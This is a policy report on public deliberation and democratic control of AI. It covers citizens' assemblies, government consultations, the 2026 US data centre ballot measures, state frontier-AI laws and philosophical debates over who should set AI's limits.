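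Combining the results would be difficult. Participants at a Geneva workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) wanted each community to adapt its recruitment and style of discussion to local custom. That would probably help people to take part, but it would make the results harder to compare. If Nairobi drew its members by lot and Lyon invited local associations, their conclusions might differ because of the recruitment. The central office would also have to choose which of several hundred reports to show the diplomats, which would give it considerable influence.

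No UN body is known to have adopted the proposal. Its supporters had made a similar request before the session, when Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) urged the chairs to name questions for public deliberation and invite assemblies to report to the 2027 Dialogue. The white paper was then launched at an official side event, and the Swiss foreign ministry contributed to the initial funding. In September 2026, though, the Citizens' Track on AI was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies and had only an interim secretariat.

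Under the resolution, the 2027 chairs must take account of "contributions from other stakeholders" when they draw up their common understandings. They could probably include reports from assemblies among these contributions without a new vote in the General Assembly. Switzerland, which hosts the next major AI summit in 2027, could also give assemblies a way to contribute there.

### What a global assembly would take

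The more ambitious design is a single assembly whose members are drawn by lot from the whole world. Choosing them is the hardest part. If the assembly had 100 members for 8.2 billion people, each would represent 82 million. India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States 4, and Iceland would have about a 1 in 200 chance of getting one.

No list of the world's inhabitants exists from which to draw these people, so organisers could start with places:

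1. A computer draws 100 places, with each place's chance proportional to its population.
2. A local organisation near each place recruits perhaps six willing people of different ages and backgrounds. It lends equipment to those who are offline.
3. A second lottery picks one of the six from each place, so that the 100 members together resemble the world's adults in sex, age and education.

The second step is the weakest, because a local charity will tend to find people it already knows. Organisers would also need governments to permit the assembly, or at least tolerate it. If China refused, the assembly would lose a sixth of its members and one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Even if it agreed, the other members could not be sure that the Chinese members spoke freely.

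If the members spoke 40 languages, interpreting directly between every pair would involve 780 combinations (40 × 39 / 2). Interpreting everything through English would reduce this to 39, but a remark from a Tamil speaker to a Swahili speaker would then be translated twice and might lose some of its meaning. If interpreters waited for each speaker to finish, meetings would also take roughly twice as long, so sixty hours of meetings would contain only about thirty hours of discussion.

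The following invented budget assumes that members meet online for 60 hours, everyone earns $30 an hour, and they all then meet once in person.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 people × 60 hours × $30 | $180,000 |
| Interpreters | 60 people × 60 hours × $30 | $108,000 |
| Facilitators | 20 people × 60 hours × $30 | $36,000 |
| One meeting in person | 180 people × $3,000 | $540,000 |
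| Total | | $864,000 |

Recruitment, briefing materials and permanent staff would add to this, so the real cost could easily be several times higher. AI translation would save money on interpreters, and not meeting in person would save more. Even so, members would spend a total of 6,000 hours on the subject, compared with about 500 for a round of the Global Dialogues, which has ten times as many participants.

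The political theorist Hélène Landemore doubts that there is time to begin with an assembly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three tiers:

- AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what nobody should ever let it do. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months.
- Some participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
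- National and local assemblies, and referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

The first tier is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But a large number of answers does not make them representative. Suppose that 60 percent of the world's adults want some rule but 70 percent of chatbot users do. A random survey of 1,000 users will give roughly 70 percent, and a survey of 100 million users will give almost exactly 70 percent, which is still ten points above the figure for all adults.

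The companies would also control the software used to ask the public how to restrain them. Landemore acknowledges that chatbots are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation that found many of them hold more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. She suggests having several models check one another and relies on the slower tiers to correct any remaining bias. But if those tiers never happened, the companies would still have a text they could call the will of humanity. Governments could reduce that risk by committing money to the later tiers before the first one began.

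### Local deliberation

Critics of a global assembly would rather fund local and regional consultation. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue for what they call AI localism, the view that communities and regions govern technology best where they use it. They object that there is no global public authority "with teeth". They also argue that local people know how an AI system affects their schools or hospitals, can see whether officials listen to them, and are more likely to accept rules they helped to write.

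Verhulst and Chwalisz's main example of failure is a global citizens' assembly on climate. It ended with seven one-sentence statements, including one that all governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

Global consultations can produce specific results when their questions require a choice. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 64 percent of participants wanted a fund that could not help everyone at once to start in the poorest regions, even where AI had not caused the poverty. The objection about power is harder to answer, because no such fund exists and nobody has to create one.

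The evidence for localism is also weaker than it looks. Verhulst and Chwalisz cite a database of 153 local efforts to govern AI, which shows that such efforts are common but not that they work better. They mention the Belgian panel as a model, but European negotiators had settled the AI Act before that panel met, so being close to decision-makers could give it little influence over the law.

Localism works best for decisions about using AI. A county can decide whether a machine answers its emergency calls, and its residents will live with the result. But the few places that can make decisions about building frontier AI contain a small part of the people affected. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If deliberation belongs only where officials and companies decide, Americans might discuss whether to slow AI down without Nigerians and Indians being consulted. Those groups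 may want different things. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 80 percent of participants in sub-Saharan Africa thought it likely that AI's benefits would reach their region, the highest share of any region, and a slowdown could delay those benefits.

A global consultation can have some influence without a world government if someone with power agrees in advance to consider the result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* calls such a partner a "committed audience", and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took this role in its earlier assemblies. A promise to consider public opinion is weak, since a company can consider it and carry on as before. Under a stronger promise, a company or regulator would name a decision it had not yet made, put it to people in dozens of countries, and publish its reasons if it rejected their advice. Verhulst and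 Chwalisz might accept this, as they want local and global deliberation to work together and object mainly to spending heavily on a single world assembly.

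## What have governments and voters done with public opinion on AI?

Public opinion on AI has had the most effect where people could vote on a specific project. In 2026, dozens of American communities voted to restrict data centres or keep them out. A few states have made frontier AI companies disclose more about safety, as most people want. Most people also seem to want AI development slowed, but no state has done that. Written consultations appear to have had the least effect.

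### Three consultations

Very few people reply when a government invites comments on AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They listed the people and organisations that responded, examined how each government had publicised its call for comments, and looked in later documents for evidence that the replies had made a difference.

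| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Residents per reply | About 1 million | About 700,000 | About 50,000 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36%) |

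The American agency, the NTIA, announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry gave people just over a week to respond and posted the call on social media five days before the deadline. It didn't attach the draft roadmap, which one respondent had trouble finding.

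Australia made more effort to consult the public. It took written submissions for two months and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants, as well as 11 smaller round tables. The Robodebt scandal may also have helped the consultation. While it was under way, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, so Australians had a recent example of the harm a badly run algorithm can do.

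Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said that citizens' comments had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found the same structure and content as in the draft, with no changes attributed to comments. The US NTIA's report mentioned the consultation but did not show how it had influenced the conclusions. Australia's interim response linked some submissions to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless concluded that none of the three governments had really changed its policy in response to the comments.

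That is a little unfair to Australia, whose expert group worked until September 2024. It is hard to tell from published documents whether comments changed anyone's mind. In the United States, many anonymous respondents wanted AI models to remain open, and the NTIA advised against restricting them for the time being, but it might have given the same advice without the comments. The effect of comments is clearest in Colombia, because the draft and final version appeared only about two weeks apart and can be compared directly.

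Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which an average of 32 percent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. If so few expect to be heard, advertising consultations better might still attract mainly the firms, academics and enthusiasts who reply now.

### Votes on data centres

A binding vote is much harder to ignore. On 3 November 2026, 10 states had 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of the industry won 40 of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted the same number. Its summary of the results, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), lists 27 successful measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans,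 twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have allowed or supported data centres.

The measures asked quite different things, as four of them show.

| Place | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard, Ohio | Whether to ban data centres | 76% for the ban |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Whether to rezone four areas so that data centres could be built | About 80% against |
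| Boulder City, Nevada | Whether to allow data centres on about 14,000 acres of city land | Nearly 71% against |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Whether large industrial projects should need an independent review and a public hearing | 76% against |

The Hubbard figure comes from an unofficial and incomplete count in The Vindicator's *Hubbard voters show overwhelming support for data center ban* (2026). After Wilmington's city council approved the rezoning, residents collected signatures to put it to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four decisions, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

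The industry's only win, a doubtful one, was in Harwood, a town of about 940 people. The council had already cleared the way for a large data centre in 2025, and the measure would have affected only later projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor denied the vote was a simple referendum on data centres. He had opposed the measure because it also covered other businesses and would have been expensive for a small city to apply.

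The measure's supporters complained instead that they had learned of the data centre only about three weeks before construction began, and that the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). They also blamed the measure's defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*). Some of the 325 people who voted no may have disliked data centres but thought the new rules would hurt other firms.

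The wording on the ballot seems to have mattered. Lundry's tracker includes 47 measures on that day, slightly more than the other counts. The side that wanted restrictions averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures whose text contained the words "data center" and 64 percent in the other nine. Without Harwood, the second average would be about 69 percent. The remaining gap of seven points could be due to the wording, but also to differences between the towns.

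Across all 47 measures, about 73 percent of some 260,000 votes went to the side that wanted restrictions. This is close to the three national polls described earlier, in which between 71 and 81 percent of people with an opinion opposed a data centre in their area. The opposition to local data centres that people express in polls therefore appears to be real.

The votes on data centres can't measure national opinion, because opponents largely chose where they took place. A town where everyone welcomed a data centre would have had little reason to hold a vote. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September reached the ballot through citizens' petitions.

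### Bills, water or AI?

Lundry thinks that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see. In Boulder City, the official arguments were about water and electricity on one side and money for the city on the other. A Pew survey of 10,548 adults, described in Gibbs (2026), *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*, found similar worries across the country. Fifty-four percent said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, and half said they were mostly bad for household energy costs.

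The wording of the measures also fits this reading. Many prohibit data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, whatever their computers do. Such a rule would ban a large centre that stored films or bank records but allow a 20-megawatt centre that trained AI models, so someone who wanted to limit AI itself would probably have chosen a different rule.

But AI was probably part of some voters' reasoning. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a local ban fell when the alternative included safety rules for the AI systems and retraining for workers. Neither measure would make a data centre quieter or reduce its water use. So at least some respondents must have been thinking about what the AI would do, unless they just preferred any option with more safeguards.

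A local ban on data centres does little to slow AI if the company can build in the next county, but many bans together could raise costs and cause delays. Rogelberg reports that companies such as OpenAI are offering perks and community benefits to win over residents. These offers may settle an argument about a town's electricity bills or tax revenue, but they would not satisfy anyone who opposed the data centre because of the models it would train.

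Ohio already had 125 local data center moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). State governments have moved in the same direction as the towns, but less far. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium that would have paused projects of more than 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). The governor vetoed it, and MultiState, which follows state legislation, reports that communities then turned to local ballots.

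Politicians have also become less eager to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11 percent of 473 recent data centre bills would introduce or increase incentives, compared with 32 percent of 308 bills in an earlier review. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, and most bills never become law. Still, the number of incentive bills fell from about 98 to 54 while the total rose, which suggests that legislators had noticed the change in opinion.

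### AI in the midterm campaigns

By August 2026, opposition to data centres had "transformed the midterm election landscape", according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026), and Trump had come to the industry's defence. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his Senate campaign. He called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", as *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports, and he won.

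It is less clear whether the issue decided many votes. *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026) reports an exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The libertarian magazine Reason ran an article titled *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But in the Cygnal poll, only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote.

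The two results can be reconciled because the polls measured different things. The exit poll asked voters to rate the importance of AI and data centres, and they could give the same rating to several other issues. Cygnal counted people whose vote AI had driven. A voter who was mainly concerned about high prices, and who blamed data centres for part of her electricity bill, could have called data centres a major factor in the first poll and named prices in the second. The Associated Press also found that AI and data centres motivated voters less than the cost of living did.

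In Nevada, a quarter of voters called data centres a crucial factor, and those voters preferred the Democratic candidate for governor by more than two to one. The political scientist David Damore told Heath that they probably already leaned Democratic, and that he had seen no evidence that the issue had increased turnout.

Boulder City is an example of how little a strong opinion can matter in an ordinary election. On the day that nearly 71 percent of voters rejected data centres on city land, about 77 percent re-elected a mayor who had been open to one. If the same people voted in both contests, at least 48 percent of them rejected data centres and voted for the mayor. A city council candidate who campaigned mainly on opposing data centres finished third in a race for two seats.

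### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

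Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had such a requirement when the bill was signed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without an auditor, a regulator has to rely largely on what companies and their employees disclose.

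None of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations only to define which models count as frontier models. A company may train a model far above the threshold as long as it meets the duties that apply to frontier models.

Two earlier proposals came closer to limiting AI development. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but the governor negotiated changes to the bill that removed it. Both proposals would still have allowed companies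 to build more capable models if they could keep the risk low enough.

The three laws match public opinion only in part. Most Americans want more regulation and independent safety standards. The laws provide some regulation, but they let companies largely write their own frameworks, which fall short of independent standards. Illinois comes closest with its audits. The laws do nothing for the majorities who say AI development is too fast or would accept a pause, or for the eight in ten who think it very important to protect workers.

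Federal policy is further from what voters tell pollsters they want. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is voluntary, although most voters say they want new rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the AI Policy Institute's poll six months later, few voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

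In July 2025 the Senate sided with the states, voting 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The vote only preserved the states' power to regulate AI, and Congress has not passed its own general law on frontier AI.

### Why broad support may not become law

The main reason is probably that most voters give AI low priority. By contrast, a company that expects a law to cost it millions will read every clause and remember how each legislator voted.

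The industry can also spend money on elections. In 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Even when the target wins, such spending may deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to write.

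Federal opposition also means that a state that passes a strict law may have to defend it in court, and Congress could still override it. This gives legislators a reason to choose modest rules that resemble those of other states, and companies a reason to ask for them. The three laws may be similar partly for this reason, though it is also easier to copy a text that has already passed one legislature.

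People who want to restrict data centres may not all support the same law. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell. Yet campaigners for a constitutional amendment to ban centres of more than 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. Some of the 71 percent may have thought an amendment too permanent. Others may never have been asked to sign, because collecting that many signatures takes a large organisation as well as public support. The campaigners now hope to put the amendment to voters in November 2027, Montminy reports.

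Local opponents of data centres had fewer of these problems. Their councils already controlled land use, and a few hundred signatures could be enough to get a vote. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) described the same contrast in June, when state bills were struggling but towns and councils were winning. Towns don't control how capable OpenAI's next model will be, so people who want to limit that need state or federal action.

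### Growth and security

Some people would say governments are right not to turn poll answers into law. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, but officials have to consider how many jobs and how much tax revenue would be lost at a slower pace, and what China might do in the meantime. In Boulder City, supporters of data centres pointed out that the city's leases to solar companies were expiring and that it would need other income, but voters could reject the data centres without deciding which taxes to raise or services to cut.

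Local votes can also block projects that most people want. Suppose that ten towns all want the country to have one more data centre, but each would prefer it to be in one of the other nine. If each town votes separately, all ten will refuse and it won't be built. The industry could therefore suffer forty defeats even if a national majority wants some data centres built. A state or national government can better weigh the benefits for everyone against the burdens on one town, and it can compensate the town.

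This argument has limits, because the public has considered growth and security to some extent. AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China well below human control, and most respondents in the University of Maryland's study still favoured regulation after hearing that it could harm innovation. But neither study made people choose how much growth they would give up, so governments can reasonably say that the answers don't settle the matter.

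Growth and security are also better reasons to reject some policies than others. If a government refuses a pause because of China, poll results can't refute its argument. But it needs a different argument for refusing independent audits, because audits would delay companies far less.

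## Should the public set the limits of AI development?

Governments have mostly declined to slow AI, though majorities tell pollsters that it is moving too fast. Whether governments are wrong to decline depends partly on who should decide. Someone can accept the poll results and still think that specialists, elected governments or the companies that build the models should make the decision.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

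Many AI companies say they want to democratise AI, but few mean putting it to a vote. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase.

| Meaning | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application |
| Development | More people can build or alter AI | Stability AI letting anyone download and modify its image model |
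| Profits | More people share in what AI earns | A clause binding a company to donate part of its profits if they exceed, say, 1 percent of world output |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | An assembly that decides whether a company may release a model |

Giving the public control over AI can conflict with letting more people use and develop it. For example, an AI system that discovers drugs is useful to a fairly small number of researchers, and someone could also use it to find poisons. If the public decided that only licensed laboratories may run it, governance would become more democratic but use and development would become less so, although the medicines could still reach everyone.

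Seger and colleagues prioritise governance because they think spreading AI is good only if the people affected want it to spread. They would prefer a company to say "broad accessibility" when it means only that more people can use its product. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended releasing models openly by warning against leaving the technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". But a company that releases a model openly also makes that decision alone.

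### A say for people who bear the risk

The simplest argument for public control is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* argues that the people an AI system is most likely to affect should have this say, including the power to make decisions. Seger and colleagues add that competition tempts companies to be reckless. They compare AI developers with BP, whose cost-cutting largely caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

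Being affected by a decision is weak grounds for a vote on it, however. A baker loses money when a rival opens across the street, but few people think the baker should have a vote on whether the rival can open. Some theorists would therefore give an equal vote only to people whom a decision binds by force, as a law does. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont explains why force matters. She writes that scientists may ignore views they have disproved, but a political majority owes its opponents reasons that engage with their views, even if it thinks they are wrong, because it imposes its decisions on them and they have an equal right to make the law.

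People can choose not to use a chatbot, so this argument gives outsiders little claim to decide how it talks. But nobody can opt out of an attack by AI agents on the whole internet, or of human extinction, so catastrophic risks that a few companies impose on everyone are more like laws than products. The case for a public say is therefore stronger for limits on frontier AI than for how chatbots talk, although companies have consulted people mainly about the latter.

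Even if ordinary people are exposed to a risk, they might not manage it well, and voting for a government that manages it for them might be enough.

### Are many heads better than a few?

Hélène Landemore, who wants chatbots to begin a worldwide consultation on AI, has also argued that large, varied groups make better decisions than small, able ones. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they see a problem, look for solutions and predict results.

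She relies on mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. When a group averages its members' predictions, it benefits equally from ability and diversity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their predictions.

Suppose an AI system will eliminate 100 jobs in a town, and three residents predict 80, 100 and 150. Their average prediction is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The residents' individual squared errors average about 967. Averaging partly cancels out their mistakes, and the difference of about 867 equals the variance of their predictions.

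Landemore argues that diversity matters more than ability when a group solves a problem by discussion, because members can discard bad ideas and build on good ones. People chosen for their ability have often had the same training and tend to think alike. Adding more people is the easiest way to add diversity, and when only a few can take part, she would rather choose them by lot than elect them.

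One weak point of the argument is that mistakes don't cancel out if everybody makes the same one. If the three residents had predicted 140, 150 and 160, their average would have been 50 jobs too high. Landemore replies that a free society that encourages dissent will rarely lack both accuracy and diversity. Her reply is less reassuring for superintelligence, which nobody has experienced and many people know from the same films and headlines.

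*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* presents a proof that the assumptions behind the result on discussion can't hold when there are only two options. The result therefore wouldn't support a yes-or-no debate on a pause, though it might support an assembly that drafts its own proposals. It also assumes that members can recognise a better solution, but two people who weigh earlier cures differently against a risk of catastrophe may never agree on which solution is better.

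Landemore's argument supports a public role in finding facts and inventing options more strongly than a public role in choosing between values. This is nearly the opposite of the common view that experts should handle the facts and the public should handle the values. She would not fully accept this contrast between facts and values, because she thinks questions of justice also have better and worse answers.

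### What the public would think if it were informed

One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so most people have little reason to study AI policy, and an ordinary poll records what they think without having studied it. James Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and discuss. He holds that this gives officials a reason to follow its result, which an ordinary poll does not, and his argument doesn't require the public to be wiser than experts.

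In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin argues that no method can fully provide political equality, mass participation and deliberation at once. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but can't make them deliberate. An open meeting may produce good discussion, but the people who come are not typical of the public. Fishkin gives up mass participation to keep political equality and deliberation.

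His argument assumes that an informed public would reach roughly the same answer regardless of who informed it. There is some reason to doubt this, since people who discussed practical uses of AI became more positive about it, while an audience that heard about extinction became more afraid. If two accurate briefings can lead people to opposite conclusions about a pause, whoever chooses the briefing largely determines the conclusion. Weinberg has a similar worry about AI tools for deliberation, since private firms often design them and so decide how to frame trade-offs and which information counts as relevant.

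Randomly assigning participants to different briefings would measure how much the briefings influence their views. If supporters and opponents of a pause each wrote one, and both groups of readers reached similar views, Fishkin's claim would be more credible. If they didn't, officials would know not to treat either result as what an informed public thinks. Ministers face the same problem when civil servants or lobbyists brief them, usually with less scrutiny.

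### Deferring to strangers

Suppose an assembly with fair briefings voted for a pause. Lafont's objection is that if the vote settled the matter, everyone outside the assembly would have to obey a few strangers whom they did not choose and who may not share their values.

She calls this politically blind deference. People defer blindly in her sense when they have no reason to expect someone's decisions to match those they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about AI and supports a party that usually shares their values does not.

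Lafont argues that when a mini-public is divided, outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does. Following the majority can also mislead others about how much support a proposal has. In her example, a proposal that would have won 65 percent in a referendum wins 80 percent because people with no view copied the mini-public, and the proposal's opponents then face a majority that looks overwhelming.

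One reply is that if 65 of 100 well-chosen members back a pause, a citizen with no idea what she would have concluded as a member has roughly a 65 percent chance of agreeing with them. Lafont herself accepts, in answer to the political theorist Robert Goodin, that deferring to majority rule is not blind, because it will most often give you your way. This reasoning seems to apply to some people who follow a mini-public, but not to those with reason to expect that they would disagree, such as a patient whose best hope is a drug that faster AI research might lead to.

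Lafont also poses a dilemma for defenders of mini-publics, in the abstract of a 2015 paper quoted in *Lafont* (2020), a blog post. If a recommendation takes effect only after the wider public has debated it, the mini-public was an unnecessary shortcut. If it takes effect without that debate, by her reasoning it bypasses the citizens who must obey it. But a mini-public may be useful even if it isn't strictly necessary, because it can give a public that rarely thinks about AI something definite to debate.

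Lafont doesn't want to abolish mini-publics, but she rejects letting their recommendations replace citizens' own judgement. Two of her critics, André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, suggest that citizens should look into the arguments for themselves if a recommendation contradicts their opinion or passed by only a narrow margin, such as 52 percent, or if they are undecided. She finds this entirely plausible.

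### Expertise, speed and rivals

Landemore draws on Protagoras, a Greek thinker who defended the Athenian assembly, to answer the common view that AI is too technical for the public. The Athenians listened only to shipbuilders when they wanted to build a ship, but let anyone speak when they discussed the public good. Similarly, experts should judge whether a test can detect a deceptive model, but anyone should be able to speak on how much danger people should accept for the sake of faster medical progress.

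Technical questions about how to limit AI are hard to separate in practice from questions about what the public wants. For example, a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would still let companies improve their models by reinforcement learning. The public might object to that if they knew about it. Members of an assembly therefore need to hear from experts who disagree with one another, and to have enough time to find out why they disagree.

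Public deliberation can also be too slow. Snohomish County received its assembly's recommendations about a year after deciding to hold one, and Dario Amodei forecasts that AI agents could become far more dangerous in that time. Software can process replies faster, but Weinberg warns that rushing 50,000 replies through an AI system in two days leaves out the slow reflection that deliberation is meant to allow.

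An assembly could decide in advance what a company must prove before training a more dangerous model, so it wouldn't have to judge every new model itself. Inspectors could apply that condition within days. People's views on acceptable risk probably change more slowly than the models do.

Competition between states is a harder objection to answer, since a limit chosen by Americans would not bind China. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann wants officials to question the logic of the arms race before they join it. Zimmermann observes in *How to really democratize AI* that Europeans who fear falling behind tend to copy OpenAI or Google, as if no other path were possible.

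Competition between countries is an argument against particular limits on AI development, since a rival government would not slow down just because citizens elsewhere questioned the race. Citizens can weigh this argument like any other. It counts against public control itself only where the decision depends on secrets, such as intelligence about how far behind Chinese companies are, or where negotiators need room to bargain.

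Zimmermann concedes that democracies are slow and vulnerable to misinformation, and that they sometimes ignore science. But she argues that control by company boards is worse, and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions. This is a good argument against leaving AI to companies, but not against leaving it to elected governments and their agencies.

### The case for better agencies

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues for roughly that. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, and gives five reasons:

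- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy.
- It is redundant, since it overlaps with the ways in which societies already govern themselves.
- Participation uses up resources, and this leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so that the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
- It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

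The reply to the first reason is that people cannot opt out of a catastrophe. Whether public limits would be redundant depends on how well existing institutions work, and Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. The worry about oversights is more persuasive. In November 2026 American voters voted on data centres, which they could see and blamed for their bills, but no ballot measure covered the AI models that run in them.

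Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to sceptics in general in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but object to dismissing the idea too early.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. Zimmermann (2026), in *Democratizing AI*, also calls for institutional reform, along with civic participation and public ownership. Both could support an AI regulator that has to explain its decisions and answer to elected representatives, but they would disagree about whether citizens should also take part directly in its decisions.

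### Consultation after the decision

A company can hold a forum about a model it has already decided to release, then say that it listened. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* links companies' interest in public input to a broader search for legitimacy, and notes that they draw heavily on deliberative ideas of democracy, which favour structured, orderly discussion. The paper argues that people need the means to contest what companies do. People who contest a decision can raise their own questions, whereas members of an orderly forum mostly answer the ones they are given.

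Zimmermann notes that several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData, that hide its origin. She wants citizens to have a say before officials sign such contracts.

Three kinds of evidence would count against the charge, and each has a loophole.

| Evidence | What the organiser does | How the exercise could still be empty |
|---|---|---|
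| A binding mandate | Promises in advance to carry out the result | The organiser asks only about trivial matters |
| A duty to respond | Answers every recommendation by a set date, with reasons | The reasons are a formality |
| Published changes | Shows its plans before and after the consultation | It would have made the changes anyway |

A binding mandate is the strongest of these. Kyi and colleagues imagine one for the data that companies use to train AI. An assembly chosen by lot would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether to consent to that use and on what conditions. The assembly could also refuse, so its mandate would not be empty. But Lafont's objection would apply in full, because if the assembly consented, millions of absent people would count as having consented too.

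Under a duty to respond, officials still make the decision but must explain it, which avoids most of her objection. Published changes are the easiest to fake, although an organiser can make them more convincing by publishing its own plan before it hears from anyone. Weinberg suggests that independent auditors trace recommendations through later decisions and record how officials weighed or discarded them.

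OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec after consulting the public. The revisions are evidence that the public can influence how a chatbot behaves, but not that it can influence whether the company builds a more powerful one.

### Deciding before the effects are known

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

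Chatbots are already at the late stage of this dilemma, with more than a billion people using AI. Superintelligence is at the early stage, where a limit would disrupt few existing businesses but nobody can be sure what it would prevent. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake, and to keep that ability for as long as possible. He didn't think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma.

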